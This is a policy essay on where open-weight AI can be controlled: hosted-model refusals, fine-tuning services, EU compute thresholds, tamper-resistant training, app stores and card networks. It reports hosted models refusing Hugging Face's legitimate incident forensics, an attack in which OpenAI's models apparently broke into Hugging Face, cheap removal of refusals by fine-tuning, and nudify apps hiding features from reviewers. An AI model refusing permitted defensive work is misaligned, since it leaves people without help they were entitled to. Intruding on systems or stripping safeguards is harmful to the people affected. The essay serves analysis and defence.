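Users can also lose access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered that no foreign national use two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic paused both for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Fable was available again by the following month, but security companies had lost a tool without warning. Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model this way.

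Refusals are another reason, and they affect people with legitimate work as well as people with something to hide.

### The July 2026 investigation

The attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted to use language models to read the log, work out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of exploit code to the models.

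Claude Opus and Fable refused much of this work, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The log and the credentials in it also never left the company. Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission".

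Most victims of a break-in don't have Hugging Face's computing power. But a commenter on the company's disclosure wrote that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of investigation.

A good objection to this story is that defenders could already apply for access with fewer refusals. ITPro reported that Anthropic invited security professionals to join its Cyber Verification Program when it released Opus 4.7 in April. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the programme gave accepted organisations reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. Applying was free and could be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and had an application approved within three hours. OpenAI had a similar programme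 but added Hugging Face to it only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

So Hugging Face could have prepared better, and it might have got approval during the investigation. But PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* points out that the programme didn't cover Fable, and that some security teams reported blocks even on models with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic also required members to let it retain their data, which is a lot to ask of a company whose logs contain stolen credentials. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a study of the incident, argued on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that the fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process.

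Robinson, in *The HuggingFace Hack*, doubts that the investigation needed a language model at all. There is no evidence that ordinary forensic methods would have failed, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in promoting AI for every task. Robinson also criticises the company for first trying to send details of a live incident to an outside provider, when that provider might have been the source of the attack. (It wasn't, since Claude is Anthropic's model.)

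These objections weaken the claim that Hugging Face had no other choice, but they don't remove the advantage of keeping the data in-house. Hugging Face wrote that the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a tested local model ready before an attack. Anthropic has since added an access level for incident response and malware analysis that includes newer Mythos models. If programmes like this work well, fewer defenders will have to leave hosted services because of refusals, though attackers can still switch to local models without anyone's approval.

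### Defaults and the power to stop a user

Hugging Face could use its influence over llama.cpp to promote safety. For example, the feature that downloads models from its hub could warn users about a model without safeguards, or list safer models first. This would affect people who accept whatever model a single command downloads. It would have much less effect on someone who wants a particular model, because that person can load a file from disk or delete the warning from the code.

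The companies that supplied the parts of a working local model can't stop someone from using it, because it runs without connecting to anyone else's machines. Gmail is different because every message has to reach Google's machines, which gives Google control over its use.

They regain some influence when the user wants a better model, since a new one has to come from a developer and may need a newer runtime. How much this matters depends on the misuse. An old image model can still make fake nude pictures as well as it ever did. An old model for finding security flaws may become less useful as newer models find the same flaws and people fix them, although it will still work against anyone who hasn't installed the fixes.

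## Can fine-tuning services act as gatekeepers?

People who run an open-weight model can also change it. A small change needs only one processor, but larger changes need many processors and engineers who can keep them working together, so companies often pay a fine-tuning service to do the training. The service can learn more about a customer's plans than most other companies in the chain. But removing a model's refusals, the change that matters most for misuse, is cheap enough to do without a fine-tuning service.

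### What a fine-tuning service does

A customer of a fine-tuning service chooses a model, uploads examples of what it should do, and gets an altered version. The American company Thinking Machines Lab offers one such service, Tinker, which runs on the company's own clusters. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* explains that the company handles scheduling and breakdowns. Tinker uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights for each customer, so many jobs can share the same processors. Together AI, Fireworks and the large cloud companies sell similar services.

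Customers have to upload their data to Thinking Machines' servers, as *Tinker Is a Hosted Fine-Tuning Service for Open Source LLMs* notes. The company therefore has the training data, the original model, the altered model and the customer's account. An ordinary host sees only prompts, and a single prompt may reveal little about what the customer wants, while several thousand training examples usually reveal much more.

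Many customers then pay the same company to run the altered model. In July 2026 Fireworks (2026) announced that 95 per cent of the tokens it serves come from "models that have been specialized". Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives the figure as "more than 95%". The figure comes from the company's own press release about raising $1.5 billion, which doesn't define "specialized". Some customers may have trained their models elsewhere, and a few large customers could account for most of the tokens. But Fireworks serves 40 trillion tokens a day, so even a tenth of the claimed share would be almost 4 trillion tokens a day from altered models, to which safety tests of the original models might not apply.

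### How concentrated the market is

Nobody seems to have published market shares for fine-tuning. The closest available figures are for tokens served, which reflect how much models are used, not how much they are trained. Fireworks serves 40 trillion tokens a day, or 280 trillion a week, well above the 164 trillion that the router OpenRouter handled in October. Together reports more than 400 trillion a month, or about 13 trillion a day, according to Constellation Research. Fireworks may therefore be about three times Together's size as a host, but it is unclear which trains more models.

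Other choices include Google's Vertex AI and Hugging Face's training tools. Nvidia has invested in Fireworks and agreed to buy Hugging Face.

OpenAI is leaving the market for self-service fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job from 6 January 2027. OpenAI never gave customers the weights of the models they fine-tuned, but those who switch to an open model can often get the weights, which makes it harder for anyone to supervise what they do next.

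### Checking the customer and the data

A service can check a customer's identity before training starts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) require customers to give accurate account information, not hide who they are, and confirm that they aren't on US sanctions or export-control lists. The terms don't mention checking documents, so a customer willing to lie might get through. A real name is still useful to investigators afterwards, and having to give one probably deters some people.

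The next thing a service can check is the training data. Thinking Machines has the "right (but not the obligation)" to monitor what customers upload, so it may not do so. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic search for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm in the data customers use to fine-tune OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and GPT-4 models. If the search finds too much, the job fails, and customers can't change the threshold. The categories don't include hacking or weapons, which are among the main worries about the strongest open models.

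Screening also blocks legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a fine-tuning job that Microsoft's system rejected because of 70 violent examples. Ayala's organisation needed the examples to build a classifier, and it already had permission to change the content filters on its finished models. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, an OpenAI customer complained about the rejection of a file that OpenAI's own moderation model had not flagged.

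A screen can be too strict with such customers and still miss harmful data. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that checking examples one at a time catches far less harmful material when someone has deliberately hidden it, and concluded that services also need defences during training. A service is in a good position to add them because, as *Antibody* (2026) points out, it controls the whole training process. It can change how the model learns so that the model keeps its refusals and still gains the skill the customer asked for.

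### Testing the altered model

After training, the service can test the model. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the altered model and refuses to deploy it if too many answers are harmful. But a model can pass a standard test and still behave badly in the situation the customer has in mind.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried a more thorough approach. They gave an AI agent the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to score each job's risk from 0 to 10. The test set had eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones, and the agent audited each job 20 times. They chose the harmful jobs because ordinary moderation of the data had missed all eight, so cruder attempts would be easier to catch.

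| What the agent could use | Audits of harmful jobs that caught them, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Its own questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data, its own questions, and harmful requests adapted to the job | 47.7% |
| All of these and summaries of the data | 4.2% |
| All of these, summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

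The agent did much better when it could read the training data and then question the model about that data. A fine-tuning service can do this, but a hub that receives only the finished model can't.

The exact percentages are unreliable. A drop in detection from 47.7 to 4.2 per cent just from adding summaries is implausible. There were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means one false alarm, and a couple of unusual scores can change the result a lot. With five false alarms allowed, the last three rows are all between 57 and 61 per cent. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and a current one would probably do better.

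Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when harmful jobs are rare. Suppose a service runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which 10 are harmful. At the best rates in the table, the agent would flag about 6 of the harmful jobs and 100 of the others. Cancelling all 106 would anger many good customers, so someone would have to review each one. Some false alarms would still be useful, because ordinary training can accidentally weaken a model's refusals and the customer may not know.

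### Letting the weights go

Finally, the service decides whether to hand over the fine-tuned weights or keep them and run the model itself. If it keeps them, it can monitor for misuse and refuse requests, as any host can.

Tinker's terms let customers download altered versions of certain open models. After a contract ends, customers who haven't broken the rules normally get 30 days to collect their files. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions for the company's own models that still apply after download. It covers modified versions and bans removing safeguards to produce prohibited content. Like other licence terms, this ban mainly binds businesses that the company could find and sue.

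A service could refuse to release the weights of any model that failed its tests. A service that never released weights would be hard to sell, since being able to own and move a model is a large part of the appeal of open weights. Fireworks, for example, promises companies "specialized intelligence they own".

### Cheap changes and expensive ones

These checks can only stop customers who need the service, and removing a model's refusals doesn't require it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that standard safety training has consistently failed within dozens of steps of harmful fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the model's weights after a batch of examples. The paper estimates that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Many people can skip the fine-tuning, because hubs already carry thousands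 of models with their refusals removed.

Teaching a model a substantial new ability is much harder. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires running the model repeatedly and having a reliable way to score its attempts.

The coding-tool company Cursor did this on a large scale for Composer 2, released in March 2026. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Fireworks AI's *Cursor Composer 2* says Cursor trained the model further on text and code, then used reinforcement learning on long programming tasks. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report*, this took custom code for Nvidia's Blackwell processors, a training system spread across several regions, and hundreds of thousands of simulated coding environments. Cursor hasn't said how much the training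 cost.

Cursor still used a service for part of this. Responding to reports that Composer 2 was built on its model, Moonshot said that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' platform for reinforcement learning and inference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes this as done quietly, so Fireworks presumably knew that Cursor was building on Kimi K2.5 before the public did.

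Some projects fall between these extremes because a small team can manage them only with a service. VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here* describes a Stanford laboratory that used Tinker for reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's accuracy at turning chemical names into formulas rose from 15 to 50 per cent. The researchers said they could not have achieved such a gain before without major infrastructure support. That task is harmless, but a small group with harmful intentions could benefit from the same help.

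### When a modifier takes on legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and European Commission guidelines explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original model. The modifier then has to document the changes and the new training data, but not the whole model. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

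Composer 2 makes a good example. Call the computing used to train Kimi K2.5 one unit. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that about a quarter of the computing in the final model came from the base. The total is therefore about four units, of which Cursor added three:

3 ÷ ⅓ = 9 times the threshold

Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85 per cent of the total for Composer 2.5, which was released in May on the same base. That is 0.85 ÷ 0.15 = 5.7 units, or 17 times the threshold. Cursor would presumably count as a provider if it offers these models in the EU, unless it could show that a model made for coding isn't general-purpose.

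A fine-tuning job that removes refusals uses far less compute than the threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold corresponds to 5 trillion, and a job with 500,000 tokens uses one ten-millionth of that.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risks (roughly the most capable ones) and one-third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. If an Nvidia H100 processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the higher threshold would cost about $4.6 million and the lower one about $46,000.

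*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expected few modifications at the time to reach the one-third threshold. It also describes the threshold as a presumption, with the final judgement made case by case. The Commission could perhaps argue that a change that took little compute was significant because it made a model much more dangerous, but its FAQ suggests it doesn't plan to. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

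A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should write documentation, but it does almost nothing about models whose refusals have been removed. Fine-tuning services could help apply the threshold to larger jobs, since they know which model a customer started from and measure compute for billing.

### Making models harder to alter

If nobody can supervise cheap modifications, developers could try to make them more expensive, for example by training refusals that survive further training. So far this has mostly failed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of modification on 21 open models, five of which had special defences. It scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted only modifications that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. For every model, at least one modification pushed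 the harmfulness score above 0.74.

Papers on resistant refusals often sound more hopeful than this because researchers usually test a defence against a fixed amount of training, while a real attacker can continue. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Few Steps Further*. They tested six defences on four models with extended training, and in all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than when its developer released it. The defences still had some value, since one kept harmfulness low on one model and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable. Casper and colleagues likewise found that defences said to withstand thousands of examples or more lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and others take a different approach, described below.

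The other approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the original training data. Then someone who removes the refusals gets a model that complies with dangerous requests but lacks the knowledge to fulfill them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for biological threats and found that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens.

Rathi and Radford filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute, compared with about 30 times less when whole documents were removed. The filtered model did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.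 The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but their largest model is still tiny next to GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

Filtering training data has gaps too. Casper and colleagues note that a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant document, and many models can now search the web. An attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss didn't work. Filtering seems to suit whole fields of science better than narrow topics, and it may not suit hacking at all, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It also has to happen before release, so it can't help with models people have already downloaded.

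Where filtering does work, it makes fine-tuning services more useful as a safeguard. Someone who wants the knowledge that was filtered out has to collect good training data and teach it to the model. The computing may still be cheap, but if they upload that data to a service, the service has something specific to look for.

### Who can do without a service

Fine-tuning services clearly pass one of the three tests for a chokepoint, because they can see what they handle and refuse it. The share of use that passes through them is unknown, but it is probably large for companies that want a customised model and small for people who want a model that doesn't refuse requests.

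How hard it is to bypass fine-tuning services depends on the job. Removing a model's refusals without them is very easy. For reinforcement learning on a very large model, a rich company can hire engineers and rent the machines directly, though the cloud company could then tell that a big training job was under way. Being turned away by a service would most hinder a small group that knows a dangerous subject well but can't run a large training system. Even that group could take the same data to another service. Services could make this harder by warning each other about jobs they refuse on safety grounds, but no public arrangement for this seems to exist.

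## What can app stores and payment companies stop?

Fine-tuning services can refuse people who want to change a model, but most people only use finished products. They install an app or open a website, and usually pay by card if there is a charge. Two app stores handle most of the installs and a few card networks handle most of the payments, so they are the most concentrated layers that the public deals with directly.

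Android runs on roughly 70 per cent of the world's smartphones and Apple's iOS on nearly all the rest. If their main app stores had the same shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be about 5,800 (70² + 30²). Those shares would overstate Google's position, because Android owners can install apps from elsewhere and phones in China mostly use other stores. They would understate Apple's, because in most countries iPhone owners can get ordinary apps only from Apple.

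Visa and Mastercard carry most card payments outside China. They set rules for the banks that serve merchants, and they can fine a bank for keeping a merchant who breaks those rules. Mastercard also runs a shared list of merchants that banks have dropped for serious reasons, and other banks check it before taking on a new merchant. So a merchant can change payment companies and still be subject to the same rules. Apple and Google also act as payment companies when they process purchases inside apps, and they keep up to 30 per cent.

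### Parler

The stores used this power on social networks before they used it on AI products. Apple refused to carry Gab from the start, and Google removed it in 2017. Google removed Parler, another network popular on the American right, on 8 January 2021, and Apple did the same the next day, both over posts that encouraged violence around the attack on the US Capitol. Parler's website kept working until Amazon, which hosted it, cut it off on the night of 10 January.

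Parler came back online in mid-February with a smaller host. Apple readmitted the app in May, after Parler agreed to hide some posts from iPhone users while leaving them visible on its website. Google readmitted it in September 2022. A new owner shut the network down in April 2023, though it later relaunched.

Parler's users mostly went elsewhere. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used records of what large panels of Americans did online. While Parler was down, the chance that one of its active users visited a similar network on a given day rose by about 11 percentage points on computers and 16 on phones. The removals badly damaged Parler, but these users' overall activity on such networks, including Parler, did not fall. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much activity moves elsewhere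 after a removal.

### Apps that undress people

A "nudify" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude picture or video. Apple and Google both ban such apps from their stores. The first large count of 2026 was *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January by the Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of the non-profit Campaign for Accountability. The project's researchers searched for words such as "nudify", installed dozens of apps and gave them AI-generated pictures of clothed women. They found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could fully or partly undress the women. Of these, 38 were in both stores, making 64 different apps in total.

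After the researchers and CNBC contacted Apple and Google, Google removed 31 apps and Apple said it had removed 28, though the researchers counted 27. More than 40 per cent of the listings in each store were still up. Apple later restored two of the 28, according to Techyes' *Nudify apps ttp report google apple app stores*.

In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* tested the top ten results for seven search terms. About 40 per cent of the apps could undress someone. The stores also ran adverts for some of these apps, and their autocomplete suggested searches that led to more. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), published in October, used accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. By then both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but "face swap" and "AI photo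 editor" still worked.

| Investigation | Apps that could undress someone | Downloads | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January 2026 | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google | 705 million | 27 or 28 by Apple, 31 by Google |
| Tech Transparency Project, April 2026 | 18 of 46 tested at Apple, 20 of 49 at Google | 483 million | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |
| Tech Transparency Project, October 2026 | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | Some by each company; no total given |

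The download totals don't measure how many people made fake nudes, because many of these apps are general photo or video editors and the totals include everyone who used them for something else. The jump to 5.5 billion probably comes mostly from the broader search terms used in October, since the 135 apps averaged about 41 million downloads each.

The difficulty of checking what an app can do seems a better explanation for the stores' laxity than the researchers' suggestion that it may be due to the money the stores earn from these apps. The January apps had made $117 million over their lifetimes, so at 30 per cent Apple and Google could have received at most about $35 million between them, which is very little for either company.

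Face-swap apps are difficult to check because the feature that puts a friend's face on a film star can also put it on a naked body. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swap apps by hand. They could make non-consensual nudes with 109 of them, and another 16 refused only some attempts. A store that enforced its rules strictly would have to remove most of these apps or make the developers add filters.

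Some developers added filters after the January report. When the researchers retested DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, the apps no longer produced nudes, though they still put women in bikinis. That may be a better result than removal, because a filter also restricts people who already have the app. Removal only stops new installations, and in October, apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones.

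Other developers deceive the reviewers. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites linked to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company. AI Forensics, which had earlier tested the image apps on Hugging Face, investigated the network. 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, explains that people who installed one of the apps from its ordinary store page got a tool for trying on hairstyles and clothes, while people who came through an advert on Meta's platforms could get a different screen, loaded from a website, for making sexual images. On 11 September, 27 of the network's apps were on Google's store and 21 on Apple's.

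Apple removed 19 apps after the magazine WIRED sent it the web addresses involved. Apple said the apps had followed the rules when it reviewed them, and the developers had changed the web content afterwards. In October Apple banned features that appear only after approval. Enforcing the ban will be hard, because an inspector who doesn't arrive through the right advert may see only the hairstyle features.

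### Grok

In early January 2026, X users were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people, including children. *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, called for the companies to drop both the X and Grok apps from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem. The senators also argued that doing nothing would undermine Apple's and Google's claims in court that their app stores are safer than direct downloads, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Apple, Google Pressured to Ban Musk’s X, Grok Apps*.

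Both apps stayed in the stores, but Apple applied pressure privately. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter that Apple sent the senators on 30 January. Apple had found both apps in breach of its rules and asked for a plan to moderate content. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again, warning that it might remove the app. Apple approved a later version of Grok that it considered much better.

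It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to Apple, because regulators in Britain and the EU were also investigating, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop on 16 January (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). NBC News found that rewording a request could still get round some of the new limits.

By spring, Grok's own apps refused to undress women in the Tech Transparency Project's tests. But an iPhone app called Uncensored AI, which sent its users' pictures to xAI, produced a topless image on request. Its developer said they hadn't known Grok could do this and tightened the settings. Apple's pressure had changed xAI's own app but hadn't stopped xAI's servers from producing the same kind of picture for another company's app. This gap would be wider with an open-weight model, because an app maker could run the model without going through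 the company that built it.

### DeepSeek

European data-protection authorities tried to use the app stores against DeepSeek, whose app sends users' data to China. Italy's authority asked the company about this in January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The app disappeared from both stores in Italy on 29 January, and the next day the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

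Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app or meet the EU's conditions for sending data abroad. DeepSeek did neither, so in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The Act required the companies to consider the report but not to agree with it, and neither seems to have announced a decision. South Korea had more success. New downloads stopped there in February 2025 and resumed in April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled data.

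None of this affected the weights of DeepSeek's models, which stayed on Hugging Face. Perplexity, an American search company, was already running DeepSeek's R1 model on its own machines, and its app stayed in the stores. That outcome is acceptable to a privacy regulator, because the prompts no longer go to China, but it would be a failure for a regulator worried about what the model can do.

### Civitai and the card companies

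Civitai, a site for sharing image models, sells memberships and Buzz, a currency users spend to generate images. In 2023 Stripe processed its payments, although Stripe's rules exclude adult businesses. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* pointed out the contradiction.

Payment processors put pressure on Civitai in April 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm and several fetishes. Civitai also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people, and made that content harder to find.

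Civitai lost card payments despite these concessions. Its *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users on 20 May that the card processor would stop serving the site that Friday. The processor left a day early, without warning, and users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card. Civitai had urged them to buy annual memberships before the deadline, and it promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and to have a new card processor within about a month.

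On 22 May the site also announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, even innocuous ones. *Policy Update* (2025) describes this as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" that Civitai had to meet within days. So the ban did not win back the old processor or guarantee a new one. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media later found that volunteers had copied thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face.

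In October 2025, Civitai announced that Civitai Green, which allows only safe-for-work content, would become a separate site with its own Buzz and card payments (Civitai, 2025). The main site would stay "freedom-first" and keep adult content. Civitai doesn't seem to have published how much income it lost, but it was evidently willing to run two sites to restore card payments on one of them.

*Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (404 Media, 2025) reports that a competitor, Tensor.Art, soon came under the same pressure from payment companies and restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities in July 2025. Payment pressure is stronger than a ban by one inference host because rival websites that want to accept cards all depend on the same few networks, while a customer whom one host refuses can try another.

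### Ways round the stores and the cards

Someone who can't find an app on their phone can use a website instead. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) reports that the sites San Francisco was suing had more than 200 million visits in six months. Apple can't remove a website, but a court can act against its owner. Ten of the sites had closed by June 2025, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). One company, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again.

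Android owners can also install apps from outside Google's store, though this is becoming harder. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps normally on certified Android phones, even from other sources. Google planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend the rule worldwide from 2027. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, warned that the plan would end its project. After protests, Google promised a way for experienced users to accept the risk and install unverified apps.

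The identity checks would make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name. But Google says it checks who made an app, not what the app does, and the disguised apps had got into the official stores. The checks are a greater risk to an honest developer who needs to stay anonymous, perhaps because a government dislikes the app.

Apple is losing some control over how iPhone users get and pay for apps. EU law has forced it to allow other app stores in the EU, though Apple still checks each app for malware and other basic problems. In the United States, a court ordered Apple in April 2025 to let apps send customers elsewhere to pay. If nudify apps did that, Apple would still control their distribution but would no longer see or handle the payments.

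Cryptocurrency and bank transfers can replace cards, but they are less convenient, so most impulse buyers probably won't use them. A service can also make money from adverts. The Tech Transparency Project found that Collart gave people up to four free videos a day if they watched adverts. Someone who runs a downloaded image model at home needs neither an app store nor a card.

### Laws that target the companies in between

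California has gone furthest in making intermediaries responsible. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) covers anyone who provides a service that keeps a "deepfake pornography service" running, which could include a payment company, an app store or the host that runs the model. If a victim or a public prosecutor sends such a company evidence and it doesn't stop providing the service within 30 days, the law presumes that it is knowingly or recklessly helping. A victim can then claim up to $50,000, or $250,000 if there was malice. Prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if there was malice. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Section 1708.86 of the California Civil Code*.

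It has two large gaps. It applies only to services whose "primary purpose" is making sexual deepfakes, so the maker of an app marketed as a face-swapper can claim that its purpose is jokes. It also exempts anything protected by Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, is trying to get around the second gap. In July 2026 he demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 apps within 28 days and cut ties with the apps' developers. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) explains that Chiu bases his argument on the stores' role in payments because courts have often treated app stores as only distributors of other people's work. Apple removed three of the apps and began closing the developers' accounts. If courts accept the argument, other cities and states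 could copy it. In May, 55 civil society groups had asked state attorneys general to sue the two companies (EPIC, 2026).

The EU's planned ban on nudification tools instead targets the people who make and use them. This avoids arguments about how much a payment company should have known, but the ban is hard to enforce against a developer who lives abroad and uses a false name. A rule for intermediaries works better in that case, because Apple, Google, Visa and Mastercard can't disappear to avoid enforcement.

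California has also passed a law that will require devices to sort users into four age groups and send each user's group to apps, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. This won't do much about nudify apps as long as age ratings rely on developers' own descriptions of their apps. In April, 31 of the nudify apps had ratings that made them available to minors.

### Who decides what people may sell?

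The main objection to using these companies is that they make rules for speech without the safeguards of a court, so a merchant may get no hearing, clear reason or appeal. 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes* reports that Stripe dropped WishTender, a wishlist site that didn't allow nudity, while it was processing payments for Civitai. Payment pressure has also reached video games. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* quotes a warning that going after the games site Itch.io was "hamstringing the future of arts and communication".

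Defenders of the removals can reply that a fake nude of a classmate abuses a particular person, who also had no hearing and can't wait years for a judgment. The stores' rules against these apps are also public. These arguments are convincing for apps that advertise undressing people. They are weaker for Civitai's ban, which also covered a harmless portrait of a politician, and weaker still for WishTender.

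Officials can also use private companies to do what the law forbids them to do directly. In 2015 an Illinois sheriff, Tom Dart, pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried adverts for sex work, and both did so within days. A federal appeals court held in *Backpage.com v. Dart* that the sheriff's threats violated the First Amendment. A statute like California's is easier to defend than an official's letter, because it defines the conduct and courts can review it. But the 30-day deadline encourages a cautious payment company to drop a customer first and check the evidence later. When a store removes an app, the EU's Digital Services Act entitles the developer to reasons and a way to complain. A similar duty for payment companies would answer much of the objection.

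### Are they chokepoints?

Apple's store comes close to passing all three tests for iPhone apps. Nearly all of them go through it, developers can't easily avoid it, and Apple can refuse an app. But Apple sees only the app, not what happens later on the developer's machines, and a website is often a good enough substitute for users. Google's store is easier to avoid. Neither store controls an open-weight model, since a model can reach people through many apps or without any.

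Card networks handle most of the money a business can expect to earn from selling pictures to the public, and replacing them is hard, as Civitai found. They see only the merchant and the amounts, so they depend on reporters, victims or prosecutors to tell them what a site sells. They can put a commercial nudify service out of business or make it change its rules, but they can't stop someone from sharing a model for free or using one at home, because there is no payment to block.

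## Which safety measures can work at which layer, and against whom?

App stores and card networks have power over businesses because businesses need customers. But someone who already has a model file can use it without anyone else's help. Email, blockchains and social networks are therefore useful comparisons for some layers of open-weight AI but misleading for others.

### How far the precedents carry over

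Email and social networks connect people, so exclusion hurts even someone whose server works. A shop whose messages Gmail rejects can't email many of its customers. Gab kept running after Mastodon's servers blocked it, but its members could no longer talk to most of the network. A downloaded model doesn't need these connections, so it works just as well if every other company refuses to deal with its owner.

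| Precedent | Closest counterpart in AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's rules for bulk senders | App stores and card networks, which a business needs to reach paying customers | Someone who uses a model privately has no customers to lose |
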